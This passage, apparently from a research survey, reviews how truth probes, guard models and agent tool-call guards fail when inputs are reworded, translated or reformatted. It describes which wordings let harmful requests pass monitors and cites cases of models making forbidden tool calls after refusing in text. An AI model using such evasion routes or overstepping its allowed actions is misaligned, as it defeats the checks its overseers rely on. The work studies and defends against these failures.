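Steering seems to have made the model use any passage it was given, relevant or not. For every method, accuracy fell at least as much with distractors as it rose on the intended task. The other three models also lost accuracy with distractors. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.25 to as little as 0.01.

A distractor adds content, so this tests a change of context rather than paraphrase. It is still relevant to format because products that search for documents often put irrelevant passages in the prompt. Testing the steered model only with good passages and with no passages would not have revealed the problem.

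### Factual answers change without steering

Even an unsteered model may answer the same factual question differently when the instructions around it change. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) generated 18,486 multiple-choice questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested 18 open models on them. They presented each question with seven neutral sets of instructions, including concise, conversational and official ones, without changing the question or its options.

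Compared with the standard instructions, the concise ones lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points and raised Granite-3.3-8B's by 14.8. These are the largest drop and gain across all models and neutral wordings, but the drop is about twice ITI's 13-point gain on LLaMA-7B. The changes also partly reflect how often a model guesses, because every question included the option "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B chose it so often that its accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from random choice.

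Two further versions suggested a specific wrong answer, and one of them attributed it to an expert. Depending on the model, the more damaging version overturned 9% to 79% of previously correct answers. However, models switched to the suggested answer at most 27.5% of the time, and many moved to "I don't know" or another option. Because these versions add false information, they test resistance to pressure more than stability under paraphrase.

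### How much truth remains readable

A model's answer can change without a change in its internal representation of the fact. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for changes in the representation itself. They altered true and false statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the clauses into the film character Yoda's word order, negating them, or translating them into French or Spanish. They then measured how well a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own stated judgement could still separate true statements from false ones.

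To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is higher for text that a model predicts less well. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that statements with high perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rare in that data.

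On simple original statements, such as facts about cities and animals, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues compared datasets by fitting a line to the neural network probe's AUROC against perplexity. The standardised slope was −1.76 for MMLU, −0.77 for OpenBookQA, −0.47 for TruthfulQA and −0.43 for the simple statements. These slopes are not drops in AUROC. The MMLU slope is also uncertain, because a later analysis with the same model and type of probe gives −0.53.

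Separation in the model's representations declined about as steeply on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set. Larger model size didn't help the neural network probe, whose slope was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, and −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B.

Translation reduced separation markedly without raising perplexity, so a developer couldn't rely on perplexity alone to identify inputs where a probe might fail. Some of that loss could come from errors in the French and Spanish machine translations.

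Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, so their results measure how much information about truth a probe can still read after training on examples of the change. A deployed probe stays fixed and would usually do worse, because the information may still be there but in a different direction. The experiment also leaves out ordinary paraphrase, which they considered more realistic but hard to generate reliably.

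### Negation and the fixed probe

Negation shows how different the two tests can be. Unlike a paraphrase, it changes whether a statement is true. "Paris is in France" is true, and "Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe that detects truth should change its output too. Haller and colleagues' retrained neural network probe separated true from false negated statements as accurately as it separated the originals.

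In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied it unchanged to statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was nearly perfect on the first type but had an AUROC of about 0 on the second, meaning that it ranked nearly every true negated statement below every false one.

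An AUROC of 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one, so the activations still contain the information needed to separate them. Reversing the probe would correct its scores on negated statements but make its scores on plain statements wrong. Poulis and colleagues found that a direction whose meaning flips with negation dominates these early layers. In the middle layers, a direction that tracks truth in both cases dominates, and the fixed probe worked on negated statements there too. A developer who chose the layer by accuracy on plain statements alone could easily have picked an early one.

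*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives further evidence that the information is present. In six base models and their chat versions, probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly. Several of the base models still answered questions about those statements poorly, but the training that turned them into chat models corrected this. A model's wrong answer about a negated statement therefore doesn't show that a probe would fail on that statement.

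### A direction that failed on paraphrases

The most worrying result on paraphrase comes from Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari found a direction that almost perfectly separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations, but it did little better than guessing on reworded versions of the questions.

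Zolfaghari used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to an existing model, to train two versions of each of five models: an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. The probe had to distinguish the activations of the two versions, rather than true and false statements within one model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Test | AUROC |
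|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original wording | 0.9997 to 1.000 |
| MMLU, using the direction from TruthfulQA | 0.913 to 1.000 |
| TruthfulQA with words replaced | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA with sentences restructured | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA translated to another language and back | 0.52 to 0.58 |

The high score in the first row does not depend on having seen the same questions in training. When Zolfaghari repeated the cross-validation with all the answers to a question kept on the same side of the split, AUROC fell by at most 0.0192.

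But the probe may have learned to recognise the version of the model, regardless of what the model said. Zolfaghari tested this by training two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. That probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, which is some evidence that the honesty probe was not just recognising the version. However, when the score is already at its maximum, it is hard to tell how much honesty and model version each contribute.

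Zolfaghari concludes that the honesty direction is tied to the surface wording of the questions. This is hard to accept because the direction transferred almost perfectly to MMLU in four of the five models, even though MMLU questions differ from TruthfulQA questions in wording, subject and style. A direction that depended on wording should have failed there as well. It is also odd that replacing a few words did as much damage as translating the whole question twice.

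More likely, something besides the wording changed. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and acknowledges that the model versions in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. If the direction came from one pair of versions and the activations from another, it could have failed even on the original wording. The paraphrase results don't include a score for the original wording of the same 106 questions, which would have shown whether it did. Without that comparison, the drop to between 0.52 and 0.59 is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrase.

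Zolfaghari also tried steering with the direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. At the strengths tested, many of the replies Zolfaghari inspected degenerated into repeated words.

### Instructions and conversations

Other experiments changed only the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. The probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy at some layers when the researchers added the question.

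The wording of the question mattered far less. Asking whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", or whether the model was able to evaluate it, produced directions closely aligned with the first. This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can survive paraphrase, at least of the instruction. It also suggests that developers should train probes on prompts that give the model the same task it will have in deployment.

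*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) placed 5,202 true and false statements in short conversations. Probes trained on the statements alone worked well when the conversation ended with the assistant's true or false claim, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed the claim. Training on one of the conversation formats did not solve the problem.

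The probes read only the last token, and by then the model may be representing the small talk instead of the earlier claim. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens therefore added a fixed closing phrase in which they asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved detection of earlier false claims but made detection slightly worse in some of the short formats. An unrelated phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from ending every conversation the same way.

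These results don't capture shifts in the threshold, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before applying the probe. Suppose false and true claims score 2 and 4 in one format and 7 and 9 in another. A threshold of 3 separates the first pair but labels both claims in the second as true. Subtracting the averages turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so a threshold of 0 works for each. A deployed probe scores one conversation at a time, and the right average to subtract may be unknown, so the probe could fail on a format that looks unproblematic in these results.

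### What else a truth probe can read

True and false statements usually differ in more than their truth. For instance, true statements tend to be more probable, and chat models learn that giving them is part of following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which these differences are reversed.

In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect compliance will score the false answer as more truthful. In another test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one. The last test assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief.

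All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed when the model played a character who denies established facts, such as a flat-earther. These failures were most common when true and false answers followed the same character description, so the probe couldn't use the description as a clue. The tests covered models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, larger than those in most other experiments on truth directions.

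The formatting test is the most relevant to rewording, because a user can change the requested format without changing the question. If a probe detects whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true, it could flag a correct answer in the wrong format and miss a false answer in the right one.

The choice of training data can reduce the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, so that compliance no longer predicted truth. The probe passed all three tests and gave the best overall results on the role-play data. The toy example with commands and questions used the same remedy.

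Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar benefit from varied training data. Their probes detected incorrect answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. Probes trained on a single dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, which differed in content as well as format. Training on several datasets together raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters. More elaborate probes gave almost no advantage. In a small subspace of the activations, comparing an answer's activation with the averages for correct and incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained classifier.

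## Guard models that read text

Developers can use guard models even without access to the main model's activations. But a guard is usually a language model itself, so it can be sensitive to wording too.

### What a guard receives and returns

Some guards read only the user's prompt, such as the one described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which checks each prompt before it reaches the main model and returns a verdict and a policy category. Others also read the reply. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard detects malicious prompts, harmful replies and refusals. The smaller guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) does all of this in one pass and also identifies the kind of harm and the type of attack.

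Many guards give a score as well as a label. In *Guarding the Meaning*, the score is the probability that a reply is safe, and the guard labels the reply unsafe if the score is below 0.5. A high score therefore indicates that the reply is likely safe, unlike a high harm score in the toy example. A guard that checks replies often receives the user's prompt too, with an instruction to judge only the reply.

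### Rewording the reply

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting subtle hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to the prompts, paraphrased the replies and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning.

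The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard's label. It rises with the number of paraphrases tried. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three ranges of the original score.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
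| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can move it across 0.5. Flips in the first column are more worrying, since each one changes a confident "unsafe" verdict to "safe". But the confidently unsafe band may hold very few replies. Rates of 50%, 75% and 60% could come from as few as two, four and five replies, respectively.

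Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen against human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close matches. Keeping only answers with at least 95% confidence raised this to 83%, but the filter found only 15% of the true matches. One accepted paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence implies that some people may enter, so part of that rise could be justified.

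The hand-written paraphrases provide stronger evidence. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of polite refusals and a set of agreements, with 15 to 18 rewordings each. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98 across prompts, but for at least one prompt it scored this refusal 0.96 lower than a longer one. A plain refusal should be safe after any prompt, so the low score looks like a real error. It also suggests that the guard doesn't fully follow the instruction to judge only the reply.

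### Training towards one shared score

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all paraphrases of a reply alike. For each set of n paraphrases, they computed one target p̂ from the guard's own scores and minimised the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This needs no human labels, but the result depends heavily on the target. Using the mean pushed scores towards safe, and in some guards no replies remained in the confidently unsafe band. Flip rates fell, but so did accuracy. A lower flip rate is therefore not enough to show that a guard has improved, since one that labels everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. Using the median caused similar problems.

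Their alternative is a skew-aware target. They convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

Here are two invented sets of five scores, each the mirror image of the other:

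| Scores | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In log-odds, the quartiles of the first set are −0.85, −0.41 and 1.39. The upper quartile is much further from the median than the lower one, so the target is the 25th percentile, which is a probability of 0.30. Training on the mean would teach the guard to call all five paraphrases safe, although it had scored three of them as unsafe.

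The second set shows that the method isn't always cautious, since the mean falls on the unsafe side while the skew-aware target is 0.70. If the two low scores came from the only wordings that made the harm obvious, training would teach the guard to ignore them. Whether the mean drifts towards safe therefore depends on how the guard's scores are distributed.

### What the training improved

Pinneri and Louizos report that the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, a relative drop of about 58%. But this average weights the three bands equally, however many replies each contains, and training moves replies between bands. Splitting the replies at the 0.5 threshold avoids most of this problem. The next table uses that split and adds accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels.

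| Guard | Unsafe verdicts that flipped | Safe verdicts that flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
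| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, unsafe verdicts became more stable in all six guards, but their average flip rate fell only from 68% to 45%. Safe verdicts became less stable in five of the six. If more than about 96% of replies are judged safe, the average flip rates imply more total flips after training than before.

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points (the abstract's 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy), a useful gain for training without labels. The gain also suggests that the guards didn't become consistent merely by giving every input the same verdict. Both ShieldGemma models were still wrong about half the time, so their greater consistency has limited value.

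Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained guards on styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The flip rate for confidently unsafe replies fell in all six guards, making them less likely to pass a harmful reply because of its style. Three guards became more likely to flag a harmless reply. Their flip rate for confidently safe replies rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B. The claim that the improvement generalises is therefore only partly right.

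### Consistency and calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a guard were 90% confident in every verdict but right only 70% of the time, its ECE would be 0.20. Training reduced ECE from 0.283 to 0.185 in the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.256 to 0.183 in the larger one. These are reductions of 35% and 28%, less than the "up to 40%" in the abstract. ShieldGemma improved slightly. In Granite Guardian, the best calibrated family before training, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.089 in the 2B model and from 0.087 to 0.127 in the 8B model.

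Pinneri and Louizos also argue that better calibration makes guard models more robust to paraphrase, because improving it reduced flip rates within the bands. They used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31, so the reply moves from the confidently unsafe band to the ambiguous one. No score crosses 0.5, so every paraphrase keeps its verdict. The flip rate in ShieldGemma 9B's ambiguous band still fell from 50% to 3%. They explain in their appendix that this comes entirely from moving replies between bands.

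A low overall expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide dangerous errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares general language models used as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged too much, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on the harmless items it wrongly flagged. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE, 0.127, but the highest miss rate among the ranked models.

### Softening the user's request

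These paraphrase tests reworded replies, so they don't show how a guard handles reworded prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested reworded prompts, using 647 harmful requests written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne fixed each guard's threshold at the level that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts.

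The first three columns of results show how many of the 647 requests each guard flagged. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma-4-31B, the chat model behind the guards, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered in a softer version.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
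| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

The guards therefore fail on many of the same wordings as the model they are supposed to protect. Even with the allowed false-positive rate raised to 10%, they still passed more than a third of the 344 on average.

An indirect request isn't quite a paraphrase, because it leaves part of the aim unstated. Someone with an innocent purpose might write something similar, so a somewhat lower harm score is reasonable. But the chat model usually supplied the harmful content anyway. Karne had two automated graders compare its answers with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

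Karne also steered Qwen3Guard by adding the average activation difference between indirect and blunt requests, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A direction computed the same way from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%, while a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, although the experiment covers only one guard.

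### Training on both harmful and harmless rewordings

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of prompts. The first column of results gives the share of held-out harmful requests that the guard caught, counting only indirect requests that the chat model answered. The last column gives the guard's average detection rate on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Detection on other sets |
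|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

In the third row, the guard performs very well on harmful prompts but poorly on harmless ones. Its training data contained indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings largely corrected this, much as balanced data did in the toy example.

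The guard still wrongly flagged harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. Karne reduced false positives on these to 4.8% by adding harmless prompts with such words in all three wordings, and by penalising changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text. Adding 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that sound harmful, lowered detection on the other sets from 55% to 44%, apparently because the OR-Bench prompts were mostly indirect and the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

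Paraphrase-consistency training might not solve the problem Karne found. Without labels, if a guard scores most wordings of a harmful request as safe, the training pushes it to score the rest as safe too. Karne's method needs labels, but it can correct an error that the guard makes consistently.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies a similar idea to vocabulary, pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic that use similar words. Its developers report that, across seven test sets, their smaller model misclassified an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and 9.5% of harmful ones. Those sets don't measure whether verdicts stay the same when someone rewords a prompt.

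### Guards in other languages

Larger guards do better in many languages, but not all. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guards on hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as criticism that quotes it. Across nine languages, AUROC averaged 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both its 8B version and PolyGuard, a guard built for 17 languages. No guard exceeded 0.59 in Arabic or 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, where guessing would score 0.5.

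The 8B Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. Its false-positive rates differed much less, at 26%, 29% and 20% respectively. A developer who checked only false positives could conclude that the guard worked best in Hindi. However, the guard is meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate-speech moderation is outside its intended use. The test statements also weren't exact translations of one another, so language may not explain the whole difference.

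*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares guards on the same conversations in 17 languages. Llama Guard 3 scored about 66, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B 78 and HaloGuard 2.0 itself 83 on F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one score out of 100. Newer guards are clearly better overall, but an average over 17 languages can hide a failure in one of them. For guards that judge an agent's actions, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* that translation changed verdicts more than English rewording did.

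### Why safety varies between languages

A failure in another language could come from the model, the language, the particular request or a bad translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They studied chat models' own refusals, so their results are only indirect evidence about guard models.

They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each from 61 configurations of closed models. A configuration is one model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses. Zhang and colleagues then modelled the probability of a safe response as

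P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ converts a number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

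For example, with α = 1, θ = 2, β = 0.5 and the other terms at zero, the model responds safely 82% of the time in English. A general language difficulty of 0.3 lowers this to 77%, and a prompt-specific difficulty of 1 lowers it further to 55%. A single failure rate for the language would mix the two effects.

The prompt-specific gap τ was most common in Javanese and Swahili. Translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation, although serious mistranslations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car", produced some extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Much of τ remains unexplained, since it is the residual after the other terms are accounted for.

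In 22 of the 61 configurations, harmful responses were most common in English rather than in a low-resource language. These 22 are less varied than they sound, because 16 are Grok configurations and many are the same model with different settings. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Grok models only seemed safer in other languages because they hadn't understood the prompts, but misunderstanding accounted for just 2.2% of responses.

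*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a rerun of MultiJail on 13 models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rates of unsafe responses in low-resource and high-resource languages were within half a percentage point of each other. The low-resource rate was higher by 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. Many guards are closer in size to Llama 3.1-8B than to the frontier models, so they may still have large gaps. But Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size, had a gap of only 0.7 points, so developers need to measure each guard in the languages its users write.

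## Guards that approve an agent's tool calls

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a booking system or a command line. A guard can check each action before it runs and block it if it looks unsafe. Since August 14, 2026, a guard has approved actions by default in new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on several subscription plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

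These guards matter because an agent's refusals in text carry over poorly to its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models it tested where the model refused a request in text but still made the forbidden tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker in four of five models when they chose an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, which suggests that refusal steering may work poorly in agents.

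### One action in four forms

A guard that judges one step at a time usually receives the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed action. It may also get descriptions of the available tools. TS-Guard, which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ToolSafe*, judges whether the request is harmful and whether the action follows an instruction planted by a third party. It then rates the action as safe, controversial or unsafe.

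TS-Guard learned from actions written as JSON calls, but many agents write code instead. As *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) explains, structured calls are easier to parse and audit, while code makes it easier to use loops and combine tools. The same harmless hotel booking can therefore reach a guard in several forms:

| Form | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| JSON call | `reserve_hotel` with `{"hotel": "Riverside View", "nights": 2}` |
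| Python | `execute_python` with `reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside View', nights=2)` |
| Shell command | `execute_bash` with `reserve-hotel --hotel 'Riverside View' --nights 2` |
| Sentence | I will now book a room at Riverside View for 2 nights. |

In the Python and shell forms, the agent calls a general tool that can run almost anything, and the booking appears only as text in that tool's argument.

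### Changing only the form

In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether guards give the same verdict on all four forms. They used steps from TS-Bench, which Mou and colleagues built alongside TS-Guard. The main test had 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, where the danger comes from instructions planted in material the agent reads, and 718 from AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be harmful.

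For each step, a program rewrote the proposed action as Python and as a shell command. It then parsed each version back to check it, and the tool and arguments always matched the original exactly. The request, history and safety label stayed the same, so a changed verdict can't be due to a change in meaning, as it could be in the paraphrase tests of text guards. The sentence versions are less certain to preserve the meaning, because a language model wrote them and other models checked them.

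Verdicts can also change by chance, so the test included two placebo changes. One added a trailing space to the action, and the other added the Python tool to the list of available tools without changing the action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how often each new form changed a guard's verdict, then subtracted the rate for the matching placebo. They fixed this procedure before running the altered versions.

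The results cover eleven guards: five specialised agent guards, five general-purpose models, and a second version of one of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that couldn't see the user's request. The next table leaves out that version and gives the other ten guards' error and detection rates on AgentDojo in JSON form, with the changes in percentage points under the other forms. The placebo is subtracted from the rates of changed verdicts but not from these figures.

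| Guard | False positives, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Detection, JSON | Change, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | 31% | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | 91% | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | 88% | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 99% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | 99% | +0.3 |
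| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | 90% | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | 97% | +0.6 |

The frontier models' verdicts barely changed. Gemini changed no AgentDojo verdicts under either code form. The largest change in an error rate for Gemini or Claude was a 3.4-point rise in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm, or about seven steps.

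Four of the five specialised guards were much more likely to block harmless actions when these were written as shell commands. AgentDoG blocked about 93% of them, which would make an agent nearly useless. TS-Guard's largest shift was on the ASB benchmark, where the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 37.8 points. ASB had also supplied part of TS-Guard's training data, so training on similar content didn't prevent errors when the format changed.

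Nemotron, a small open model, became more permissive on AgentHarm under the shell form. Its false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points, while detection hardly changed. This is an improvement on these steps, but only about a dozen of them changed, and the same permissiveness could let through unsafe actions elsewhere.

Rewriting tool calls as sentences had the least effect. All seven guards that accept free text, counting both versions of Gemini, stayed within 3 points of the placebo. Text guards are very sensitive to paraphrase, but here each sentence had to contain every argument value word for word, which left little room for variation. The other four guards can't process sentences because they need the tool name and arguments as separate fields.

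### How far to trust the shifts

The three largest shifts, in AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, are harder to interpret. These guards normally judge whole sequences of actions or plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to connect them to the test through adapters. All three also started from weak baselines. Their shifts show that their verdicts are unstable, but not how accurate the guards would be in their intended use. Of the two specialised guards designed for single steps, TS-Guard shifted but StepGuard didn't.

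The shell form also changes both the syntax and the name of the tool. A guard may have learned, reasonably enough, that anything sent to `execute_bash` is risky. The placebo can't rule this out, because it lists an extra tool without using it. Python has a smaller effect, so wrapping a call in a general tool doesn't fully explain the shell result, but a guard could still treat "bash" as riskier than "python".

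Each form also came in only one tidy style. Real agents write pipelines and longer scripts, which could cause larger or smaller shifts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each hosted guard only once per form. For two other guards, they reported only the placebo results because the verdicts were so noisy.

### When detections and false alarms both rise

TS-Guard caught more unsafe steps under the shell form, and Safiron's detection rate more than doubled. A test that counted only detections would make both look better. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless steps:

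balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

TS-Guard's balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829. The guard blocked about 23 more of the 352 unsafe steps, but also about 184 more of the 868 harmless ones. Safiron's balanced accuracy fell from 0.574 to about 0.51, barely better than guessing.

A guard can produce this pattern by losing the ability to tell unsafe actions from harmless ones. If it started blocking actions at random, it would catch some extra unsafe ones by luck but also stop many harmless ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard lost this ability rather than simply becoming more cautious.

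That may be right, but the figures don't establish it. Lowering a threshold also raises both rates, and it can reduce balanced accuracy if the original threshold was close to the best one. Blocking a random 23% of the steps TS-Guard had previously allowed would have caused the same rise in false positives but raised detection by only about 2.7 points instead of 6.6, so its extra blocks weren't random. Comparing AUROC between the two forms would show whether the guard ranked steps less accurately or only needed a new threshold.

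### Removing the agent's stated reason

In TS-Bench, the agent usually writes a short explanation before each tool call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted these explanations and left the calls unchanged. On AgentDojo, false positives rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG, 5.0 for Nemotron and 3.6 for Llama. Claude's false positives fell by 3.2 points with no loss of detection, apparently because the explanations often repeated the planted instructions. StepGuard's verdicts changed no more than under the placebo.

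On AgentHarm, deleting the explanation cut the detection rate by 4.4 points for the version of Gemini that wasn't shown the user's request, but didn't lower it for the ordinary version. Gemini therefore seems to infer the user's intention from the explanation when it can't read the request. The evidence is thin, since the version without the request missed only 11 steps that it had caught with the explanation. It also doesn't explain why the specialised guards changed.

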